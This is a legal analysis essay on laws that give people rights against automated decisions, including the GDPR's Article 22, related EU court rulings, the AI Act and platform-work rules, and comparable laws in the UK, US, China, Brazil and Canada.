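In 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar restriction for all member states. It argued that powerful institutions were building extensive data profiles, and that people lose influence over decisions that rest on such a "data shadow" alone. In an amended proposal two years later, it added that software produces results that look objective and beyond dispute, and that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

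The resulting 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on the automated evaluation of their personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The two reasons for this rule are brief, which supports Huq's complaint that lawmakers hardly explained what they wanted. The second reason also fits the rule badly, because an official who gives a score too much weight is still taking part in the decision. A rule about solely automated decisions covers this case only if the official's part is too small to count.

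The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 no longer requires that the software evaluate a person's characteristics, so it covers simpler processing too. It also allows automated decisions on a new ground, the person's explicit consent. In return, it gives people a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision, where the directive had mentioned only arrangements for letting them give their point of view.

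### Article 22 as a test

Lawyers can apply the article as a series of five questions.

1. Has somebody made a decision about a person?
2. Did the decision rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects for that person, or affect them in a similarly significant way?
4. If so, does an exception apply? The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, or a law must authorise it, or the person must have given explicit consent.
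5. If an exception applies, has the decision-maker provided the safeguards?

Article 22 does not apply if the answer to any of the first three questions is no. If all three answers are yes and no exception applies, the decision-maker has broken the law even if the decision was correct.

The first and third questions are easy to answer for the applicant who scored 18 against the lender's cut-off of 20. The lender refused her a loan, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

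The second question depends on how the lender works. If software sends the refusal, the decision is solely automated. The same is probably true if an officer only clicks "confirm" on every refusal. But if an officer reads the file and could approve the loan, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant has no right under it to contest the decision. Lender A in the earlier comparison had a conscientious reviewer and accepted no replies from applicants. As long as that reviewer really decides each case, Article 22 doesn't require Lender A to accept them.

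The fourth question causes the most argument. A lender that receives 10,000 applications a week could say that automation is necessary because deciding them all by hand would take 83 officers. The EU guidelines accept that large numbers can make routine human involvement impractical, but they interpret "necessary" narrowly, so automation doesn't qualify if the lender could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. One such means might be to let software approve loans and have 33 officers examine only the 4,000 refusals, at 20 minutes each. Courts could easily disagree about whether a lender must hire 33 people to avoid automating refusals.

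Consent is valid only if the applicant is free to refuse it, and she hardly is if her only alternative is not to apply. A lender that also offers a slower, manual application can rely on consent more safely. The remaining exception requires a national or EU law that authorises the decision and contains suitable protections.

If the lender can rely on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Another article of the GDPR sets a general deadline of one month for responding to such requests, which the lender can extend by two months in complicated cases. Article 22 does not state when a challenge must succeed. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, it is a standard without grounds, so a lender that considers the objection carefully and rejects it may have complied with the article.

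Lender C, which let applicants correct their data and then recalculated the score, would fail on this last question because it has no reviewer. Yet it was the only one of the three lenders to give the applicant with the false record her loan. The GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate data corrected would help her more than Article 22, and it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. But the right to correction doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider its refusal, so she may have to apply again.

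The applicant who missed a payment while in hospital has no inaccurate data to correct, but her explanation contains health data, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. Under Article 22, a solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable protections in either case. A lender would therefore need her explicit consent before having a language model read her letter and decide, whereas an officer could read it under the GDPR's ordinary rules for health data.

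### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency. Until recently, the agency could say that it made no lending decisions, and the lender could say that an employee made them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in its judgment on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

A bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase entries they believed were wrong. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The applicant complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which took no action against SCHUFA. The applicant then went to court in Wiesbaden.

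The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges in Wiesbaden had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court read the word "decision" broadly, as covering several kinds of act that can affect a person. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score was produced. The bank generally doesn't know, and the agency, which does, would have no duty to tell her.

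The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The article's wording, "the right not to be subject to" a decision, had allowed companies to argue that automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected. After the judgment, an agency must qualify for an exception before it produces the score, even if no applicant complains.

It remains unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Suppose an agency's low scores lead to refusal in 98 of 100 cases at one bank and in 60 of 100 at another. The first bank probably draws strongly on the score, although careful officers would also often agree with an accurate one. The second may not, but some of its officers may follow the score automatically while others ignore it, and an applicant can't find out which kind handled her case. The agency would be making a decision for one bank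 and only supplying information to the other, even if it gave both the same score.

The ruling also leaves a problem with remedies. The agency must offer human intervention, but its employee can change only the score. The loan decision stays with the bank, which can't change the score, so an applicant may need to get the score corrected and then persuade the bank to lend. Still, the judgment moves responsibility towards the company that can find the mistake. This matters for someone like Catherine Taylor, whose false drug charge was in the files of companies that had never dealt with her. The reasoning could well extend beyond credit, for example to a vendor whose test scores determine which job applicants an employer considers.

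### What the applicant can have explained

SCHUFA's outline of its method raised the question of how much the company had to explain. Article 22 doesn't mention explanation. The GDPR's preamble does, but a preamble creates no rights by itself, and scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made, in a case involving the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and a court later found that it still hadn't done so adequately.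 When the customer tried to enforce that finding, the City of Vienna refused, saying that the agency had told her enough.

The Court based its answer on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

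The lender in the running example could comply by writing: "Your score was 18 and you needed 20. With no missed payment on record, your score would have been 22." That is enough to show the applicant with the false record where the mistake is. The lender could just as truthfully write that an income of €48,000 would have brought her score to 20, but she would then try to earn more money instead of challenging the record. The Court linked the explanation to the person's ability to express her view and contest the decision, so the first statement serves that purpose much better. But the judgment leaves companies some choice over which changes to mention.

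Companies often answer requests for an explanation by claiming trade secrecy. The Court accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but did not let a company decide for itself what to withhold. A company that believes the information contains a secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not permit an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

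This compromise is reasonable because the authority can check the formula without publishing it, and a counterfactual about one person reveals little about the whole model. Thousands of people could learn a good deal about the model by comparing their counterfactuals, which is presumably what agencies fear. The process is also slow, and a balancing exercise that takes a year does not help a customer who wants a phone contract this week.

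Both judgments are limited to automated decisions within Article 22. Once an official takes a meaningful part in a decision, the duty under Article 15 to explain its logic no longer applies, and neither do the other rights.

### The fine on Uber

Two court cases brought by individuals clarified the law, but regulators can also act for many people at once. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it blocked drivers' accounts. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls this the second-largest penalty under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion Ireland's regulator fined Meta in 2023.

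The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. A French human rights league passed them to the French regulator, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Board dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton gives 2020 to 2022.

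Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Some of the French drivers were suspected of taking unnecessary detours to raise their fares. The authority found that these were fully automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibits, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

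The findings fit the five questions fairly easily. Blocking an account is a decision, and the driver loses all income from Uber while the block lasts, so even a temporary one has a significant effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered human involvement in 2023, when it ruled for another group of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed those cases, but the court was not satisfied that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

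Uber rejects the decision and considers the fine disproportionate. Gore-Langton reports that Uber told Reuters its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. According to the Board's notice, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber's description of its current practice isn't a defence to what happened before 2022, though it may affect the size of the fine. It also doesn't make clear whether software alone can still suspend a driver temporarily.

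The fine is about €4.8 million per complainant, but the complainants receive none of it. A driver who lost income to a wrongful block would have to claim compensation separately. The fine came more than three and a half years after the last incidents, far too late to help someone who needed to work that week. But a penalty this large gives other platforms a strong reason to employ reviewers, which may help drivers who haven't yet been blocked more than any individual remedy would.

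### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

While the Dutch regulator was preparing the fine, the Commission was trying to relax the article on which the fine was based. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU data laws. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft position from the body where national governments negotiate, notes that the Commission did not intend to weaken protections.

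The Commission wanted two changes to Article 22. One would reword the article to state that automated decisions are allowed only under one of the three exceptions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The article has already worked more or less like this since the SCHUFA ruling, but the new wording would no longer call the protection a right.

Under the other, more substantive change, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The lender with 10,000 applications would no longer have to explain why it couldn't employ 33 officers to review refusals. It would still have to let refused applicants obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result, because the Commission left those safeguards in place.

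Industry groups defended the package mostly in general terms. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by technology and medical device associations, describes the EU's data rules as overlapping, fragmented and often contradictory. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a letter from European technology associations, argues that clear, risk-based rules help businesses grow and also protect privacy. Article 22 illustrates their complaint well, because a bank that wants to give customers a decision within seconds can't be sure whether "necessary" permits it, and may get different answers in different countries.

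*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that regulators' extreme readings of the rules made reform necessary, and that the governments' drafts would give those same regulators more power. The narrow reading of "necessary" does come from the regulators' own guidelines. However, the Court of Justice has also read the GDPR's protections broadly, in SCHUFA and elsewhere, so the regulators are only partly responsible for how the rules are interpreted.

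In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS opposed a narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition could have affected automated decisions indirectly, because Article 22 protects only people whose personal data the decision-maker processes. The Commission's wording for Article 22 itself conflicts with guidelines that the Board has endorsed, under which the availability of an effective and less intrusive method counts against automation. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

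National governments seem to have sided with the critics on this point. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. In June, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed ways the latest draft would simplify the GDPR, including a longer deadline for reporting data breaches and a common definition of scientific research, but the list did not include automated decisions. The same note argues that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles, and records that many governments regretted the lack of an impact assessment.

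The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary of the agreed changes to the GDPR covers pseudonymised data, biometric checks and the training of AI systems, but mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions. The position therefore most likely leaves Article 22 unchanged.

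The Commission's version of Article 22 could still return during negotiations, which can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 1,000 proposed amendments in Parliament.

Both sides may be overestimating the effect of the change. Lenders would gain certainty about automating the first decision but would still need trained people to handle challenges. Applicants could no longer argue that the lender didn't need to automate, but few ever do, and they would keep the right to contest the decision, which is worth more to most of them. People who never challenge a decision would lose more, because a strict reading of "necessary" can currently oblige a lender to have someone review a refusal even if the applicant doesn't ask.

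### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the same decisions by imposing duties on companies. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, the management of workers and the assessment of claims to public benefits. Under Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output when there is reason not to), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

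These duties cover systems that only advise an official, which Article 22 does not. But they don't give the applicant a right to have anyone oversee her own case. If a lender's overseers are untrained, she can complain to the market surveillance authority.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a high-risk system's output, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the final decision. An applicant refused by Lender A's officer could therefore learn how the score had counted, which the Dun & Bradstreet ruling wouldn't entitle her to. She could not contest the refusal under the AI Act, because Article 86 provides only for an explanation.

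The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that the Commission had suggested a delay of up to 16 months. The governments' negotiating position set 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the governments gave final approval to the changes on 29 June 2026.

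Lawmakers postponed the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. The argument is weak in practice because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the rules that define those systems.

### Stronger rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes furthest. It applies to people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, and many of its rules on algorithms cover the self-employed as well as employees. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account, which gives workers a right to a human decision and not just to human review. These are the decisions the Dutch authority accused Uber of automating.

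The directive also entitles the worker to an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must state its reasons in writing, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a specific, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. The staff who carry out these duties must have the authority to overrule the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using it.

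Compared with Article 22, this adds a short deadline, written reasons and a remedy, and the platform can't escape these duties by adding a person to the process. A driver flagged by software for taking detours could see the allegation on the day of the suspension and reply with evidence that a road was closed. The platform can fairly object that waiting for a human lets a real fraudster keep working for a few more hours. But software can still flag the account immediately, and the platform can decide how many reviewers it keeps on duty.

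Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a driver there generally can't enforce it against a private company, because a directive directly binds only governments.

### Where the laws leave gaps

A further directive, on consumer credit, helps the loan applicant most. Under rules that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer made the final decision. She can also obtain an explanation, state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal. The directive therefore gives the applicant at Lender A a right she did not have under Article 22.

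| Law | When it applies | What the affected person can demand | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions by software alone | Human intervention, a hearing for their view, and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer credit directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a hearing for their view, and a review | November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of platform workers | A human decision on suspensions, reasons, and a review within two weeks | December 2026, through national law |
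| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on high-risk AI | An explanation | In practice, probably December 2027 |

The strength of a person's rights now depends heavily on what the decision was about. Suppose a capable official uses a score to refuse one person a consumer loan, another a job and a third a welfare benefit. The loan applicant can demand a review under the credit directive. The job applicant and the benefit claimant have no equivalent right under Article 22, because a human took a meaningful part in the decision. Once the AI Act applies, they will get an explanation but no right to contest. The benefit claimant can probably appeal under national administrative law. The job applicant may have only a discrimination claim, for which she would need evidence about other applicants.

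Tenants have even less protection, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include screening by private landlords. A family in the Arroyos' position in Europe could not rely on Article 86 to find out why a product had advised against them. The family could use Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling against the screening company if the manager merely followed its report, but not if the manager thought seriously about the decision before refusing them.

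The definition of AI creates another gap. The AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A lender's credit-scoring system would probably fall outside the Act if a committee chose the weights by hand, but inside it if the lender fitted the same weights to repayment data. A European copy of the Australian welfare scheme that averaged yearly income over every fortnight would most likely be exempt too, because it used simple arithmetic. Article 22 would still cover decisions from both exempt systems, but only if software had made them alone.

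## The right in other legal systems

Laws outside the EU mostly cover the same decisions, such as refused loans and dismissals, but they protect the people affected in very different ways. Some forbid certain automated decisions, some let people refuse them, and some entitle people to a review on request. Others require a person to check the machine's output before anyone acts on it, or require only that someone tell those affected that a machine was involved.

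### Safeguards in place of a ban

The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A lender in London may now let software refuse ordinary loan applications without showing that automation is necessary for the contract or asking for consent. The amended UK text, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), instead requires the lender to tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

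*Automated Decision Making and Data Protection*, a summary by the law firm JMW, adds that companies can now rely on their legitimate interests, which suits them better than consent because people can withdraw consent. JMW attributes the change to Parliament's wish not to stifle innovation. Like the European Commission's proposal for Article 22, the change most hurts people who never complain.

The ban still applies to sensitive data, such as health records. One exception allows a decision based "entirely" on data the person explicitly agreed to let the company process. Suppose the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital lets the lender's software read her letter, but the software also uses a credit agency's file, and she never explicitly agreed to that. On a plain reading, the exception doesn't apply. The other exceptions require a substantial public interest, which a private lender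 would struggle to show, so the lender will probably have an officer read her letter instead.

All of this depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, offers criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In every case, the person must understand the system, consider the relevant data, have authority to change the result, and act before the decision takes effect. If a bank checks 5% of its refusals, the other 95% are still solely automated. In separate guidance on recruitment, the ICO warns employers against having people review only the candidates with high scores.

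The ICO also excludes some simple rules. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, and its software applies it. A lender whose committee wrote the credit formula by hand probably couldn't rely on the same argument, because the formula evaluates each applicant's finances. But a flat rule against lending to anyone with a missed payment is closer to the card example, and it would harm the applicant with the false record just as much.

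Article 22D lets ministers override any criteria for meaningful human involvement. With Parliament's approval, they can declare by regulation that a particular arrangement does or doesn't qualify. They could use this power to decide whether an officer who confirms a score every few seconds is meaningfully involved.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which warns that people often don't know AI is affecting them. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to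 act on that view.

The committee also wants a dedicated AI law. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the law would require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and organisations would have to disclose and explain their use of AI in decisions with significant effects. That duty would help people whom Article 22C does not cover because an official took part in the decision.

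### A right to refuse the machine

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse to have the decision made solely by automated means. The article contains no exception for contracts or consent, so on paper the right is wider than the EU's. But it doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. A lender, for example, might pass the application to an officer or leave it unprocessed. Article 24 also gives no separate right to contest the result, although the law lets people correct inaccurate data and sue a company that rejects their requests.

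California's privacy regulator also lets people opt out of automated decisions. Its rules took effect in January 2026, and companies already using automated systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. National Law Review, a legal news site, lists lending, housing, employment, education and health care among the fields the rules cover. Companies must give notice before using these systems and explain them to people who ask.

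A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision, according to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*. Most large lenders would presumably offer the appeal. If 5% of 10,000 weekly applicants opted out, officers would have to decide 500 files, which would take about 167 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with 40 hours for the reviews on request in the earlier example. The applicant with the false record may also be better off with an appeal, because she can request it after she knows the result, whereas she would have to opt out before she had any reason to suspect a mistake.

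CompliancePoint lists separate exceptions for hiring and for allocating work, so a rejected job applicant may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Many loan applicants may also fall outside the rules, because California's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, while the narrower final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces one. The involvement of Lender A's conscientious officer would therefore put a refusal outside the final rules. Business groups had pressed for limits. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its powers and intruding on the work of the legislature and the governor. A later objection, which the agency summarises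 in *FSOR Appendix B*, was that even the revised rules would cover decades-old tools for tasks like calculating routine bonuses. That objection is reasonable for bonuses, but a lender's scoring formula can also be decades old and still wrongly reject an applicant.

### Review on request

Brazil's 2018 data protection law gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, including decisions that define their credit profile. The original text required a natural person to conduct the review, but the government removed that requirement before the law took effect. When Congress tried to restore it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit.

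A Brazilian lender may therefore answer a request by running its software again. Rerunning it is enough for the applicant with the false record if the lender corrects the record first, because the formula then gives 22. It does not help the applicant who was in hospital, because the formula will still give 18. The veto's reasoning also seems stronger against having a human decide every application than against human review on request, which is far cheaper.

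In Quebec, a company must disclose that a decision was exclusively automated no later than when it announces the result. On request, it must explain which personal data it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must also give the person a chance to present observations to an employee "in a position to review the decision". The applicant who was in hospital could explain her situation to that employee, though the law doesn't specify when the employee should change the result.

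Colorado goes further in one respect, because its right also covers decisions in which a human took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. A company using such a tool must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person affected can then correct false data and ask for human review.

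Under Colorado's law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, look at primary evidence, know the system's limitations and main factors, and not default to its output. The ICO sets similar conditions, but uses them to decide whether a person's safeguards apply. Colorado uses them to define the safeguard, so a lender there can't avoid the law by having an officer who meets them make the first decision.

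According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the right to correct data doesn't extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The applicant with the false record can therefore have the missed payment removed but can't demand a new score as a correction. She must also request reconsideration, which the company has to provide only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. If a review costs $25 and the lender expects to earn $20 from a small loan, the lender could argue that the review isn't commercially reasonable, even if the refusal left her without a car she needed for work.

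The law's definitions create a further gap. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review. This exclusion seems sensible for a program that sorts letters by date. But if a program summarises the hospital letter and leaves out the hospital, the officer will refuse the loan, and the lender could argue that no covered technology influenced the decision.

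Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that the law would impose heavy costs and drive technology companies out of the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also points to pressure from the Trump administration, which wants to override state AI laws. The replacement dropped the duty to carry out impact assessments but kept the individual rights. This is the opposite of the pattern that Kaminski and Urban criticised, and it leaves Coloradans more dependent on regulators to find disparities between groups.

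### Human confirmation before action

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, places the burden on employers, whereas a right to review helps only people who ask for one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the act's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to products that had led employers to fire people by mistake.

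An employer may not discipline or dismiss a worker by relying solely on an automated system. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output with other information. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) lists examples of such information from law firms' analyses, including personnel records, work product and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

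Suppose warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for three hours. Under SB 947, a reviewer has to look for separate evidence. The maintenance log shows that her scanner was broken, so she keeps her job without having to appeal. The outcome depends on whether the reviewer investigates or only finds another printout of the same data, but the law does put the burden of finding evidence on the employer.

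Legislators reduced the information a worker receives after a decision. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have entitled her to copies of her own data and the corroborating evidence. The final law entitles her to a notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and, if she asks, a description of the data the system used. It doesn't require advance notice. Newsom had vetoed a previous bill in 2025 partly because it required notices for even "the most innocuous tools". Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, still objected to "10 hoops" for each tool.

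Penalties under SB 947 are also low, at up to $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240. An employer that skips it and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $50. Most employers obey the law for other reasons, but the fine alone gives a careless employer little reason to investigate.

Canada's federal government imposes a similar rule on its own departments through a 2019 directive. Before using software to make or support an administrative decision, a department must assess its likely impact on a four-level scale. At the two highest levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A department can therefore fully automate a decision about a minor permit but not one that could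 permanently separate a family. The directive's weakness is that departments assess their own systems. Green (2021) would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and then obtain democratic approval before adopting the tool.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, a rule that is not specific to automation. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) cite the case in *Challenging the Machine* for the principle that a hearing must suit the capacities of the person being heard. They conclude that a notice must tell people enough to understand how the agency reached its decision and what they would have to show to contest it.

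In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the government owes a person. Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. This test can work badly for software, because one error can affect many people. Spending $30,000 to have an expert examine a benefits program would look wasteful if one claimant were disputing $2,000, but if the same coding error has cost 400 people $2,000 each, $800,000 is at stake.

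The law professor Danielle Citron made this point in a 2008 article on "technological due process". Her examples included a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. Nobody had voted on those rules or published them. Citron proposed that systems record how they reached each decision, that agencies test the systems, and that hearing officers learn how computers can be wrong and explain how far they relied on one. Landau and her colleagues add that an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, which requires keeping old versions of the software. They wanted binding federal standards based on a 2023 presidential order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

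Courts have sometimes allowed the use of software that defendants couldn't inspect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, software that rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy, since the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, and that they judged him by what other people had done. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not let them determine the sentence, and that reports containing the scores must carry written warnings about their limits.

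The warnings do little for a defendant. The judge learns from them that the scores rest on group data and may be less reliable for minorities, but they don't explain how Loomis's answers produced a high score. He is like an applicant who can see the "one missed payment" on her record but doesn't know that it took four points off her score. The court relied on the judge's discretion, even though the judge couldn't see the method either.

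Teachers in Houston had more success in challenging the secret software their school district used to rate them by their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the calculations. This decision is hard to reconcile with *Loomis*, but one difference is that the Houston scores could largely decide a teacher's dismissal, whereas the court in *Loomis* was satisfied that the judge had decided independently.

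Due process restrains only government, so it would help a welfare claimant but not a bank's customer. Federal credit law partly fills this gap by requiring lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons and credit agencies to investigate disputed records. These older duties apply whether or not software made the decision, and they may help the applicant with the false record more than the newer laws on automation do.

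### When an official signs

British claimants face the opposite problem, because the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply once a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq (not the Chicago professor discussed earlier) argues that an older duty in public law fills part of the gap. In a case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to go ahead with replacing them. He thought the council couldn't select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them.

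Samiul Huq would extend this inquiry to the software. Suppose a council officer stops a student's housing benefit after reading her file and seeing a high fraud score. If the vendor tested the tool only on pensioners, even a careful reading of her file would not reveal the problem. Under Huq's approach, the council would have to ask whether the tool suits the purpose and how reliable it is, and the more it relied on the score, the more it would have to ask. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that an authority unable to explain the quality of its key inputs may struggle to defend its decisions.

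Courts require little inquiry from public authorities before they make a decision, which makes challenges difficult. In a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that the authority mainly decides how far to inquire. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A council that relied on a two-year-old test report from the vendor might meet this standard. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because information about the tool becomes central once an authority relies on it heavily. Huq's argument works where a council asked nothing about the tool, but Craig's approach would do more for a claimant whose council asked a few questions and accepted weak answers.

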